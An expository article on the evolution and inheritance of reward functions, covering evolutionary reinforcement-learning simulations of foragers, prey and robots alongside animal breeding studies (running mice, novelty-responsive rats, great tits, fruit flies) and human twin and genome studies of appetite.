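A designer searching for the best reward function for one learner tests every candidate in the same worlds and scores it. In a simulated population, selection happens through reproduction instead, as agents with some reward functions leave more offspring than others. The offspring inherit their parents' reward settings with small random changes, but must learn their behavior themselves. Because the other agents also keep learning and evolving, evolution has no clear fixed point to settle on, as Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek point out in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Researchers can use such populations to see whether different reward functions can last side by side.

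### Inherited evaluations

David Ackley and Michael Littman published an early and influential simulation of this kind in 1991. Their agents lived in a grid world with plants to eat, trees to hide in, and carnivores that hunted them. Each agent had two small neural networks, which are formulas with many adjustable numbers called *weights*. The action network chose the agent's moves. The evaluation network turned what the agent sensed into a single number rating its situation. Agents inherited the starting weights of both networks, but during an agent's life, learning changed only the action network.

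An agent's reward for a move was the change in its evaluation:

reward = E(new situation) − E(old situation)

If an agent rates a cell beside a plant at 0.7 and a cell one step farther away at 0.6, moving to the closer cell earns a reward of 0.1, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat the move. The reward is the difference between the two ratings, which is the formula for potential-based shaping without discounting. Shaping normally adds to an existing reward, but here the difference is the whole reward, so the inherited evaluation network determines the agent's goals. An agent that inherited a high evaluation of carnivores would learn to approach them.

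Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution outlived the others, but they gave no statistical tests and left out many settings. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulated world and ran 4,000 trials for each type of agent. They also tested agents that used short lists of if–then rules instead of neural networks. The table gives the average number of steps before the last agent died, in trials capped at 2,000 steps.

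| | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Inheritance only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Neither | 905 | not tested |

Agents that moved at random lasted 864 steps. For neural networks, inheritance added about 60 steps when agents could learn but took away almost 70 when they could not, perhaps because learning allowed agents to correct poor inherited behaviour. Selection had little time to act in 2,000 steps. The agents inherited starting behaviour as well as evaluations, so the results do not isolate the benefit of inherited rewards.

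Inheriting both networks also makes it harder to predict how much variation in rewards will persist. If selection improves the starting behaviour until agents do well from birth, learning matters less, and so does the evaluation network that guides it. Mutations could then change what agents find rewarding with little effect on their survival.

### Rewards for food, movement and poison

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, avoided this complication by letting agents inherit only their rewards. Every newborn started with a random, untrained network for choosing actions. Its reward at each step was

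reward = w_food × food eaten + 0.01 × w_act × force of movement

Agents inherited the two weights from a single parent, with a random change to each. Eating added energy and moving used it up. Agents with more energy were more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. Kanagawa and Doya started each population with 50 agents whose weights were close to zero, and ran five populations for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations.

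The weight for food became positive in all five populations, usually rising above 4. The weight for movement became strongly positive in two populations and slightly negative in the other three. A negative weight saves energy. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a positive one gets newborns moving before they have found any food, much as a bonus for exploring would, although it makes experienced foragers waste energy. The same conditions therefore led to two different reward functions, which a researcher could not have seen by running only one population.

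The evolved weights also depended on the environment. When the food supply moved from corner to corner, the weight for movement was mostly negative in all five runs. When food was dense, agents ate more than four times as much per step, and neither weight evolved far from zero, probably because almost any reward function was good enough.

Kanagawa and Doya then added a poor food, with a fifth of the energy of normal food, or a poisonous one that took energy away. The weight for normal food still became strongly positive. The weight for poor food ranged from negative to positive, and the weight for poison was positive in most runs. Kanagawa and Doya propose that a dislike of poor food may help an agent concentrate on better food, but this cannot explain a taste for poison. Weak selection could explain both results, because an agent that strongly prefers normal food may lose little by having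 the wrong taste for something else. This fits the genetic theory that variation builds up where selection is weak.

### Robots that forage and robots that wait

The clearest case of distinct inherited types lasting in one population comes from simulated robots. In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya developed a way to evolve reward functions and learning settings with only a few robots, by having many virtual individuals take turns controlling each one. Elfwing and Doya (2014) later used this method to study mating in *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*.

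Four robots shared a small arena with 4 to 16 energy sources, and 20 individuals took turns controlling each robot. Two robots facing each other could mate by exchanging genes through infrared ports. The more energy an individual had stored, the more likely it was to produce offspring from a mating. Individuals could therefore produce more offspring either by collecting more energy or by spending more time looking for partners.

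Each individual had 51 genes. Five were the weights of a small network that chose between foraging and mating at every step. Another 42 set potential-based shaping rewards, and the last 4 set features of the learning algorithm. Individuals had to learn from scratch how to reach an energy source or line up with a partner. All of them received the same task reward, 1 for capturing an energy source and 1 for a mating.

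Elfwing and Doya evolved 70 populations of robots, ten at each of seven settings for the number of energy sources. After 1,000 generations, the robots differed in what they did when they could see both an energy source and the back of another robot. *Foragers* always went for the energy. *Trackers* with enough stored energy followed the other robot and waited for it to turn round. Foragers made up 33 populations and trackers 28. The other 9 were polymorphic, with distinct groups of both. At four of the seven settings, the population with the highest fitness was polymorphic.

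Elfwing and Doya then tested whether selection was maintaining the mixture. They took foragers and trackers from one of the polymorphic populations, combined them in various fixed proportions, and repeated each test 100 times. Foragers had more offspring than trackers when they made up less than about 25% of the population, and fewer when they made up more. This is direct evidence of frequency-dependent selection, which would push the proportion of foragers back towards 25% from either side.

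The foragers benefited from the trackers' patience. A forager mated about 10 times in its life when all the others were foragers, but almost 13 times when seven in eight were trackers. When foragers made up 25% of the population, a typical group of four had one forager, and the three trackers adjusted their paths to meet it. Trackers also did slightly better when trackers were common, but foragers gained more from each additional tracker.

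Individuals averaged about 20 offspring in the stable mixture, the same as in a population of trackers alone, and about 16 in a population of foragers alone, so a benefit to the population does not explain why the mixture lasted. If rare trackers generally had an advantage, they should also have spread in the 33 populations of foragers. Perhaps those populations never produced the right combination of mutations, or their members had not learned to mate well enough for waiting to be worthwhile.

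Elfwing and Doya distinguished foragers from trackers by the weights that determined the choice between foraging and mating. A successful mating earned both types the same task reward, though a tracker that passed an energy source to follow another robot could look like it had a stronger drive to mate. The evolved shaping rewards helped individuals learn to mate quickly. Across the experiments, each time step saved per mating was associated with about one more offspring.

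The mixture also depended on how the robots inherited their genes. The five weights were next to each other, and only 10% of matings cut and recombined the parents' genes, at one of 50 possible places. Four of these places lay between the five weights, so the chance that a mating would mix the parents' weights was 0.1 × 4/50, or 0.8%. Elfwing and Doya say that frequent mixing would have made separate types difficult or impossible to maintain.

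### Fear and attraction in prey

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, looked for differences in the rewards themselves. They added predators to their earlier simulation and gave every agent, whether prey or predator, four inherited weights:

reward = w_eat × meals + 0.01 × w_act × effort + 0.1 × w_prey × nearness of closest prey + 0.1 × w_pred × nearness of closest predator

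Effort is a fraction of the maximum force. Nearness runs from 0 when nothing is in range to 1 at contact. In prey, a negative w_pred works as fear and a positive w_prey as a liking for company. For example, a prey agent with w_eat = 10 and w_pred = −20 gains 10 for eating and loses 0.1 × 20 × 0.5 = 1 for every step with a predator at a nearness of 0.5.

Prey gained one unit of energy from each food item, and predators gained 60% of the energy of the prey they caught. Moving and staying alive used energy. An agent died if its energy fell below zero. Otherwise, its risk of death rose as it aged or ran low on energy. The chance of reproducing rose with energy, and prey needed about 20 to 30 units to reproduce, while predators needed 240 to 260. Each child had one parent, inherited its four weights with random changes, and started with an untrained network. Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation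 five times with different random seeds. Each run lasted 10.24 million steps, enough for about 490 generations of prey and 50 of predators.

A prey agent cannot learn from being eaten, so an inherited fear of predators should be useful. Fear became the more common condition in three of the five runs. In the other two, most prey evolved an attraction to predators and a strong liking for other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups may have made individual avoidance less necessary. Three out of five runs is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from 15% to 95%, so the result gives little idea of how often fear would evolve.

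Every run contained some prey with a positive w_pred and some with a negative one. In one run, the prey split into two lineages after about 5 million steps. One lineage mostly liked both predators and company, and the other feared predators and disliked company. Prey in the sociable lineage formed larger groups, while those in the fearful lineage were more often alone and turned more sharply when a predator was near.

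The turning is weaker evidence of escape than it appears. Prey could sense predators only within a 120-degree arc in front, so turning away could end the penalty even if the predator stayed just as close. Kanagawa and Doya measured avoidance by the difference between the forces on a prey agent's left and right sides, which does not distinguish fleeing from looking away.

### Lasting difference or slow replacement

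The fearful lineage overtook the sociable one between 8 and 9 million steps. Kanagawa and Doya describe the lineages as coexisting but also say that one replaced the other. Prey born after 9 million steps still included both types, so the replacement was incomplete when the run ended.

By then the lineages had been separate for about 250 generations, too few to show that selection was maintaining both. If two equally fit lineages start with equal numbers in a constant population of 350, about the average number of prey, they coexist for an average of 2 × 350 × ln 2, or about 485 generations, under the standard model of chance changes. Fluctuations in the prey population would shorten this time, but chance could still plausibly explain much of the coexistence. A better test would fix the proportions of the two lineages at different levels and compare their fitness, as Elfwing and Doya did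 with their robots.

Inheritance from a single parent also kept each combination of rewards together. A liking for predators may be safe only for prey that stay in groups. If the two lineages could interbreed freely, some offspring would inherit the liking for predators without the liking for company, and predators would probably catch them sooner. Distinct types would then be harder to maintain.

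### Better hunters, more food and static dangers

Kanagawa and Doya gave the predators small, medium or large mouths. A larger mouth let a predator catch prey from a wider range of angles. Prey that faced predators with larger mouths evolved a stronger fear, a greater liking for company and a smaller reward for eating. The average number of prey fell from 398 with the smallest mouths to 331 with the largest, but the number of predators hardly changed.

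A larger number of predators did not have the same effect. The average number of predators rose from 18.5 when food for prey grew slowest to 25.4 when it grew fastest, but most prey in the fastest-growth condition were attracted to predators. That result comes from only 5 of 13 runs, because extinctions were common. These 5 runs may differ systematically from those that Kanagawa and Doya left out, since they include only reward functions that allowed both species to survive.

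Predators with large mouths often evolved a negative reward for eating. Kanagawa and Doya propose that this kept the predators from wiping out their prey. In one excluded run, the prey population crashed and the predators died out. However, a predator that ate more than its neighbours would still have had more energy for reproduction, so the benefit to the population does not explain why restraint would spread. Alternatively, predators with large mouths may have caught enough prey by accident that selection on their reward for eating was weak.

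In a final experiment, stationary pitfalls replaced the predators. An agent lost 10 units of energy each time it hit one. Five of the seven runs avoided extinction, and in all five the agents evolved an attraction to pitfalls. Food tended to accumulate around the pitfalls, so going near them was risky but often worthwhile. Some agents survived three or four collisions. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that predators promote fear because they move, kill and multiply. The experiment changed all three features at once, so it does not show which of them matters.

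The reward terms may also have affected the result. The reward function had no term for losing energy, so hitting a pitfall was not painful. An animal that felt pain from a pitfall could learn to take the food near it while keeping clear of the edge. These agents could inherit only a general liking or dislike for the sight of pitfalls, and a dislike would have kept them away from the food as well.

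### Rewards for other agents' success

The prey evolved their liking for company under selection on individuals. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) compared selection on individuals with selection on groups, using two games in which five players collect apples. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, for which they get no reward. In *Harvest*, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so a group that picks too fast destroys its own supply.

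Each player's reward was its own score plus the output of a small reward network, whose weights evolved. In the most successful version, this network received a running total of every player's recent rewards, with each reward counting 2.5% less after every step. A player could therefore be rewarded for apples that others had collected.

Without reward networks, groups ended up with no reward in Cleanup and about 400 apples in Harvest. Wang and colleagues first gave each player its own reward network, selected players on their own scores, and matched them at random. The networks evolved to be selfish, and groups did no better than without them in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest.

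Two arrangements solved the problem. One matched cooperative players with each other, but this worked only if the players also had reward networks. The other gave all five players in a game the same reward network and selected networks on the group's total score. This worked even when players met at random. A network that made players selfish could no longer benefit from the generosity of others, because every player in the group was equally selfish.

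Members of each group shared one reward network, so their inherited rewards did not differ and the experiment could not show whether generous and selfish types would last together. Successful players also passed on what they had learned, unlike the newborn prey and robots, which learned everything afresh. Still, the reward networks evolved, whereas in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) obtained cooperation from a reward they calculated from the agents' genetic relatedness.

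The best reward networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was enough for players to find each other's rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the network's two final weights became large with opposite signs, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a more complex response that may have discouraged over-picking. The weights that combined the five players' rewards took arbitrary positive values in both games. Because players met at random, selection did little to tune these weights to particular partners.

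## Animal evidence: selective breeding and natural variation

Biologists have to infer differences in reward between animals from their behaviour, because they can't read inherited reward weights directly as researchers can in a simulation. In breeding experiments, they change an inherited behaviour and test whether motivation changed with it. In the field, they measure how natural differences in behaviour relate to survival and reproduction. Comparisons between species can reveal changes that took millions of years.

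### Breeding mice to run

Rodents find running rewarding. According to *Medial nucleus accumbens dopamine receptors modulate motivation for wheel running*, they learn to press a lever for access to a wheel and come to prefer places where they have run. In the 1990s Theodore Garland's laboratory started breeding mice for wheel running, beginning with 224 mice from a genetically varied laboratory stock. After two generations of random mating, the researchers divided the mice into eight separate lines. They bred from the best runners in four lines, known as the High Runner lines, and picked parents at random in the four control lines.

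Every young mouse spent six days in a cage with a wheel, and its score was the average number of turns on the last two days. The researchers compared each mouse only with its siblings, which had the same mother and nest, so they would not favour mice that ran far because of a good upbringing. This also slowed inbreeding.

Swallow, Carter and Garland (1998), in *Artificial Selection for Increased Wheel-Running Behavior in House Mice*, estimated the heritability of daily running distance at 0.18 before selection. After ten generations of selection, the High Runner mice ran 75% farther than the controls, mostly by running faster rather than for longer. The realised heritability, calculated with the breeder's equation, was 0.19. Parents were chosen within families, which makes no use of genetic differences between families, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 0.28.

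All four lines stopped improving between about generations 17 and 27, when the High Runners were running 2.5 to 3 times as far as the controls. The original stock had therefore contained enough heritable variation to more than double the average distance. Chance changes in gene frequencies probably don't explain the increase, because they would be unlikely to push all four lines in the same direction.

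### Motivation and physical ability

In *Does Behavior Evolve First?*, Khan, Rhodes and colleagues tested 160 mice from generation 22, near the start of the plateau, to find out whether breeding had changed motivation or athletic ability. The High Runners ran about 2.2 times as far on their wheels as the controls. But the two groups did not differ significantly in oxygen consumption when forced to run on a treadmill, in sprint speed, or in how long they could stay on a rotating rod.

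The mice also seemed able to run faster than they did on their wheels. The highest speed that any of them kept up for a minute on a wheel was 1.04 metres per second, whereas the fastest sprinter reached 2.60 metres per second on a racetrack. The comparison exaggerates their spare capacity, because the sprint covered only one metre. Still, Khan and colleagues conclude that the founders had more ability than they used and that breeding had mainly changed motivation by this stage.

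The experiment had only four lines of each kind, so it could have missed a modest improvement in ability, and it did not measure endurance directly. High Runners had greater endurance by generation 49, and their oxygen consumption was consistently higher in later generations. Ability therefore seems to have increased later than motivation did. High Runners were also more active than controls in cages without wheels, so the breeders may have strengthened a general drive to move.

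### Drugs, levers and sweet drinks

Dopamine is involved in reward, so Rhodes and Garland (2003), in *Differential sensitivity to acute administration of Ritalin, apormorphine, SCH 23390*, tested whether drugs that affect it would change the running of the two groups differently. They injected females during their most active hours and compared each mouse's running after a drug with its running after salt water. Ritalin increases the action of dopamine and noradrenaline, another chemical messenger. SCH 23390 blocks one family of dopamine receptors, the D1-like receptors, and raclopride blocks the other, the D2-like receptors. The table gives running as a percentage of the distance after salt water.

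| Drug and dose per kilogram | Controls | High Runners |
|---|---|---|
| Ritalin, 15 mg | 150% | 91% |
| Ritalin, 30 mg | 125% | 76% |
| SCH 23390, 0.05 mg | 23% | 72% |
| SCH 23390, 0.1 mg | 10% | 45% |
| Raclopride, 1 mg | 54% | 69% |

The groups differed significantly in their responses to Ritalin and to these doses of SCH 23390, but not to raclopride. Rhodes and Garland infer that D1-like receptors work less strongly in High Runners. The differences are good evidence that breeding altered the dopamine system, but weaker evidence that it altered reward, because dopamine also helps control movement. For example, Ritalin made the High Runners run more slowly, but not for less time.

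How readily an animal will work for something is a more direct test of reward. Belke and Garland (2007), in *A Brief Opportunity to Run Does Not Function as a Reinforcer*, expected High Runners to be especially willing to press a lever that released the brake on a wheel. But in a preliminary study, 13 of 16 controls learned to press for a minute of running, compared with about 3 of 15 High Runners. The main experiment used 32 females from generation 41. When each press gave 90 seconds of running, almost all the controls completed a session of 20 runs, but few High Runners did. When each press gave 30 minutes, almost all mice in both groups completed the session.

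The High Runners could therefore learn to press the lever, but they seem to have found short runs only slightly rewarding. Belke and Garland suggest a trade-off between finding short and long activities rewarding. If they are right, breeding may have favoured a reward that builds up during a long run, rather than simply multiplying a fixed reward for each turn of the wheel. The breeders had scored mice only when a wheel was always available, so finding short runs unrewarding did not lower a mouse's score.

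Thompson, Kolb and Garland (2018), in *High-runner mice have reduced incentive salience for a sweet-taste reward*, gave mice a choice between running on a wheel and drinking sweetened water. When the water contained commercial blends of artificial sweetener, High Runners increased their drinking less than controls did, but the two groups responded similarly when they had no wheels. This suggests that High Runners liked sweetness as much as controls did, but that running competed with it more strongly. Lack of time is an unlikely explanation, since both groups ran for about the same number of minutes. However, pure saccharin increased drinking by similar amounts in both groups even when they had wheels, and the mice tested without wheels came from a later generation than those tested with them.

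### Side effects and the plateau

Breeding for running also made the mice smaller. Khan and colleagues suspect that this was a by-product of higher levels of corticosterone, a stress hormone that slows growth, and not an adaptation for running. *Selective Breeding for Voluntary Wheel-Running Behavior in Mice*, the most recent study of the lines, tested whether the breeding had also impaired reproduction. Researchers kept 100 breeding pairs from generation 97 together for life. High Runners and controls did not differ significantly in lifespan or in the number of young they weaned. However, these mice had unlimited food and no wheels, so the study did not measure how running so much would affect survival and reproduction in the wild.

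It is less clear why the lines stopped improving while selection continued. Mice still differed genetically in running at around generation 20, and Careau, Wolak and colleagues (2013), in *Limits to behavioral evolution*, found that the loss of heritable variation was too small to account for the plateau. They also found that selection during the first ten generations had linked two opposing genetic effects, so that genes that made mice run farther also tended to make mothers reduce their offspring's running. Careau, Wolak and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of the additive genetic variance–covariance matrix*, calculated that changes in the pattern of genetic variation had made the response to selection four times slower than predicted.

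By generation 69, the heritability of distance was close to zero in two of the lines. Hiramatsu, Careau and Garland (2024), in *Can a Hybrid Line Break a Selection Limit on Behavioral Evolution*, crossed these lines, hoping each would supply useful gene variants that the other had lost. The hybrids ran farther at first, but their advantage faded over nine more generations of selection. Variants that made them run faster also tended to make them run for less time, with a genetic correlation of −0.58. Running time was still heritable, but this did little to help selection increase distance because gains in time came with losses in speed. The study used a single hybrid line, so another cross might have turned out differently.

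The four High Runner lines reached similar distances with different combinations of speed and time. *Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice* reports that the parts of the genome that showed signs of selection also changed greatly after running distance plateaued. Selection on a total, such as distance run, can therefore allow the mechanism behind it to vary.

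### Rats bred for their response to novelty

Huda Akil, Shelly Flagel and their colleagues have studied two lines of rats, one bred to move about a lot in an unfamiliar place ("high responders") and the other to move very little ("low responders"). The lines also differ in their attraction to signals of food, although nobody selected them for it.

To test for this attraction, researchers slide a lever into the cage and shortly afterwards drop food into a cup, whatever the rat does. *Genome-wide association study in a rat model of temperament identifies multiple loci* describes a version in which each rat goes through seven sessions of 25 such pairings. Some rats, known as *goal-trackers*, learn to go to the cup when the lever appears. Others, known as *sign-trackers*, approach the lever itself. High responders are mostly sign-trackers, and low responders are mostly goal-trackers.

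The lever predicts food equally well for both types, but *Incentive salience attribution, “sensation-seeking” and “novelty-seeking” are independent traits* explains that only sign-trackers also find it attractive. In reinforcement learning terms, the two lines seem to differ in how a secondary reward comes to motivate them. Breeding for a response to novelty may have changed how rats learn from rewards as well as what they find rewarding.

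This does not mean that a strong novelty drive makes rats sign-trackers. In a large sample of genetically mixed rats, the same study found that attraction to cues was unrelated to sensation-seeking or novelty-seeking, and that those two traits were unrelated to each other. Researchers in this area usually measure sensation-seeking by how much a rat moves around in a new place it cannot leave, which may reflect agitation as much as a liking for novelty.

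The traits may go together in the bred lines by chance. Gene variants unrelated to the selected behaviour can become common in a small, closed population. Rhodes and Garland warn that this makes it hard to interpret any comparison between one selected line and one other line, and they avoided the problem by using four lines of each kind. Alternatively, many generations of selection may have brought together gene variants that rarely occur together in ordinary rats.

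Addiction research shows a similar discrepancy. According to *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models*, unselected rats that respond strongly to novelty start taking cocaine sooner than other rats, but after prolonged use they are no more willing to work for the drug. The bred lines, by contrast, differ in several traits related to addiction. In *Alcohol-Preferring Rats Show Goal Oriented Behaviour to Food Incentives*, rats bred to prefer alcohol were goal-trackers, while those bred not to prefer it became sign-trackers. Evidently, an animal can be strongly attracted to one reward without being strongly attracted to cues.

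A breeder who selects for one behaviour also selects every other effect of the genes involved, and chance adds further differences when the population is small. High responders therefore differ from ordinary rats in more than the strength of their novelty drive.

### Rover and sitter flies

Variation in a single gene, *foraging*, produces two types of fruit-fly larva, *rovers* and *sitters*. According to Sokolowski, Kaun and colleagues in *Catalyzing change*, rovers travel farther than sitters while feeding and move more often between patches of food. The two types differ in this way only when food is present, so rovers are not simply better at crawling. However, they might differ from sitters in how they sense food or how hungry they are, rather than in how rewarding they find it.

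The gene has other effects too. *'Foraging' for a place to lay eggs* found that adult rovers lay a larger share of their eggs on poor food than sitters do. *Aggressive behaviours, food deprivation and the foraging gene* found that rovers also fight more aggressively, and suggests that this may help them take over new patches. Any of these effects could contribute to a difference in fitness between rovers and sitters.

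In 2007 Mark Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested whether frequency-dependent selection could maintain both types. They raised rover and sitter larvae together in different proportions. When food was poor, each type had its highest fitness when it was rare. This advantage disappeared when food was richer, as expected if competition between larvae caused it. They also used a mutation to make rovers behave like sitters. The fitness of these larvae depended on their frequency much as it did for natural sitters, which links the effect to the *foraging* gene.

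Elfwing and Doya's test with robot foragers and trackers followed the same logic. The fly experiment shows that selection can preserve both types in the laboratory, but not that it does so in nature. *'Foraging' for a place to lay eggs* notes that little is known about how wild rovers and sitters live, including how crowded they are and how good their food is. *How Social Experience and Environment Impacts Behavioural Plasticity in Drosophila* describes experiments in which several generations at high density favoured rovers, so differences in density between places or times could also help to maintain both types.

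### Exploration in great tits

Great tits are common European songbirds, and individuals differ in how quickly they investigate new things. Dutch researchers took nestlings from the wild, raised them by hand and tested them at one to two months old. In the scoring described in *Epigenetics of Animal Personality*, a bird could earn up to 10 points by quickly visiting four of five artificial trees in an unfamiliar room, and 10 more by approaching and pecking two strange objects, a penlight battery and a model of the Pink Panther. The researchers then bred fast explorers with fast explorers and slow with slow. Over four generations the two lines came to differ greatly, and in 2003 Piet Drent and colleagues reported a realised heritability of 0.54.

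As in the mice, the response to selection reveals usable genetic variation, but it does not show that the fast birds found novelty more rewarding. They might have been less afraid or more active. *The Female Perspective of Personality in a Wild Songbird* found that exploration scores had a repeatability of 0.40, meaning that consistent differences between birds accounted for only 40% of the variation. Birds explored faster when tested again, perhaps because the room was no longer new. *Exploratory behavior undergoes genotype–age interactions in a wild bird* found that the genes that influence exploration in young birds overlap only partly with those that influence it later in life.

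In 2004 Niels Dingemanse and colleagues reported that fast exploration improved survival in one sex of wild great tits and reduced it in the other, and that this pattern reversed from year to year. The reversals coincided with changes in the supply of beech nuts, an important winter food. The researchers expected such fluctuations to maintain genetic differences in exploration.

In 2021 Alexia Mouchet and colleagues analysed records of more than 3,500 great tits from five western European populations, each followed for 4 to 18 years. Selection on exploration differed mainly between populations and between woodland plots within them, and less between years. Differences between places can preserve variation more easily than differences between years, so this study gives stronger support than earlier research to the idea that varying selection maintains differences in exploration. Exploration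 had no effect on fitness in the average population and year, which shows that a trait can look neutral on average even if selection acts on it in most places.

Field studies have had less success in showing how exploration affects fitness. Patrick and Browning (2011), in *Exploration Behaviour Is Not Associated with Chick Provisioning in Great Tits*, found no relationship between exploration and how much birds fed their chicks. Fast and slow explorers also responded alike when the researchers increased the chicks' demand for food. Even if the birds had differed, the study could not have shown whether the difference came from reward, fear, energy or what the birds had learned about their territory.

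### Sweet taste in cats and birds

Evolution can also change what an animal finds rewarding by changing what it can sense. Most mammals like sugar, but cats are indifferent to it. *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2005) traced this to a broken gene. Mammals detect sugar with a receptor made of two proteins, and cats cannot make one of them. The rest of a cat's sense of taste works, but sugar no longer produces the signal that other mammals find rewarding.

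*Functional Analyses of Bitter Taste Receptors in Domestic Cats (Felis catus)* reports that the same gene has broken independently in several other meat-eating mammals. *From the ultrasonic to the infrared* describes it as intact in all of 42 bat species except the three that feed on blood. The pattern suggests that selection preserves the gene only in species that benefit from detecting sugar, but it does not show that disliking or ignoring sugar was ever an advantage. Once an ancestor of cats ate only meat, mutations could have destroyed the gene without affecting fitness. Alternatively, the gene may have broken first and made plant foods less attractive.

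Birds lost this gene too, probably in a meat-eating ancestor, but hummingbirds live largely on nectar. *A Matter of Taste* reports that they regained a taste for sugar through mutations in their savoury receptor, which in other animals detects amino acids. The chicken version of this receptor responded to table sugar only after researchers replaced 19 of its amino acids with those from the hummingbird version. These changes show signs of positive selection, so the taste for sugar was probably an adaptation. *Synergism, Bifunctionality, and the Evolution of a Gradual Sensory Trade-off* reports that the reconstructed receptor of the common ancestor of all hummingbirds, which lived at least 22 million years ago, responded strongly to sugar, but that of the earlier ancestor they shared with swifts did not.

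Songbirds regained the ability to taste sugar independently of hummingbirds. In 2021 Yasuka Toda and colleagues traced it to a change in the same savoury receptor that happened long before some songbirds became nectar specialists. Birds probably already found this receptor's signal rewarding, so evolution may have needed to change only what triggered the signal, without building a new connection from taste to reward.

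Similar changes can also produce differences within a species. Li and colleagues started from earlier work showing that variants of the sweet-receptor genes predicted low sugar consumption in mice. A mouse can therefore inherit a weaker drive for sugar through differences in its tongue, even if its brain responds to taste signals just as other mice's brains do.

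## Human evidence: twin, family and genome studies

Researchers cannot selectively breed people for their drives, so they estimate genetic influence by comparing relatives or DNA. Both methods rely on behaviour or questionnaire answers. As in the animal studies, a difference in behaviour could therefore start in the tongue or the muscles rather than in the reward system. In people, it could also come from upbringing.

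### How the two methods work

Twin studies compare identical twins, who share all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the variants that differ between people. Suppose appetite scores correlate at 0.60 between identical twins and 0.35 between fraternal twins. The simplest estimate of heritability is twice the difference, 2 × (0.60 − 0.35) = 0.50. That leaves 0.10 for whatever else makes twins in the same home alike, and 0.40 for individual experience, chance and measurement error. The main assumption is that the environmental influences on the trait are no more similar for identical twins than for fraternal twins. If parents feed identical twins more alike because they look alike, the calculation wrongly attributes the resulting similarity to genes.

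A *genome-wide association study* tests millions of places where people's DNA commonly differs by a single letter. At each place, researchers check whether people with more copies of one version tend to score higher on a trait. With ten million tests, the usual threshold of 1 in 20 would produce about 500,000 false associations by chance, so researchers use 1 in 20 million instead. They can also estimate the combined effect of all common variants, including those too weak to detect individually. In *Personality Genomics*, Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025) estimated that common variants together account for about 10% of the differences between people in a typical personality trait, whereas twin and family studies attribute 30–60% to genes. Rare variants, combinations of variants and unreliable questionnaires may explain much of the gap.

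Genome studies can mislead when people who carry a variant also differ from non-carriers in ancestry or environment in ways that affect the trait. If a variant is common in a region where people are less open to new experiences for cultural reasons, a study that ignores the cultural difference will link the variant to low openness. Researchers adjust for ancestry, but comparing siblings is a stronger safeguard. Each parent passes on one of their two copies of a gene at random, so genetic differences between siblings work like a randomised experiment.

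### Appetite in the first months of life

Young infants have had little time to learn what to eat, which makes their appetite especially informative. The Gemini study follows British twins born in 2007. According to *The development of emotional overeating*, 2,402 families joined, with 749 identical and 1,616 fraternal pairs. When the twins were about eight months old, their parents answered questions about the first three months, when the babies had only milk. In 2010 Clare Llewellyn and colleagues used the answers to estimate the heritability of four traits:

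| Trait | What a high score means | Heritability |
|---|---|---|
| Slowness in eating | The baby feeds slowly | 84% |
| Satiety responsiveness | The baby gets full easily | 72% |
| Food responsiveness | The baby would feed constantly if allowed | 59% |
| Enjoyment of food | The baby loves milk | 53% |

Enjoyment, the trait that sounds most like reward, had the lowest heritability estimate. Slowness had the highest, but a baby might feed slowly because it sucks weakly. The satiety scale has only three questions. In a different sample of mothers, *Developmental Trajectory of Appetitive Traits and their Bidirectional Relations* found that answers to these questions agreed poorly, with a consistency of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.80 for food responsiveness.

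Parents might also exaggerate the similarity of twins they believe to be identical. *Parental Reports of Infant and Child Eating Behaviors are not Affected* tested this by asking the parents of 1,565 same-sex pairs whether their twins were identical. Some parents were wrong, so the researchers could separate the effect of belief from that of genetic similarity. They found that belief did not affect the ratings.

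Parents' reports do not always produce high heritability estimates. *Emotional over- and under-eating in early childhood are learned not inherited* used reports from Gemini parents on 2,054 five-year-olds and concluded that children mostly learn to eat more or less when upset. This makes it less likely that the infant results come merely from parents describing identical twins as alike in everything.

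*Nature and nurture in fussy eating from toddlerhood to early adolescence* estimated the heritability of food fussiness at about 60% at 16 months and at least 74% from the age of three. Older children have more experience of food and more control over what they eat, so the higher heritability does not mean that the later measure is closer to an inborn reward. *Common genetic architecture underlying young children's food fussiness and liking for vegetables* found that fussiness and liking for vegetables and fruit share genetic influences. A child who refuses spinach may therefore have inherited a general wariness of unfamiliar food rather than a specific dislike of spinach.

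### MC4R: a known route from gene to appetite

Twin studies cannot identify the genes involved, but researchers partly understand how one gene, *MC4R*, affects hunger. It encodes the melanocortin 4 receptor, a protein on certain brain cells. *Exploring Autosomal Dominant Non-Syndromic Monogenic Obesity* describes how leptin, a hormone released by fat tissue, causes a signalling molecule to bind to the receptor, which helps control food intake and energy use. A second molecule has the opposite effect on the receptor, and the body's nutritional state determines the balance between the two. When the receptor does not work, the brain receives less of the signal that the body has enough energy.

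Wade, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of function mutations in the melanocortin 4 receptor*, sequenced the gene for this receptor in 5,724 members of a British birth cohort and tested in the laboratory how each variant affected the receptor. About 1 person in 337 had a nonworking copy, considerably more than earlier estimates. At age 18, carriers were on average about 18 kg heavier than other cohort members, but there were only about 17 carriers.

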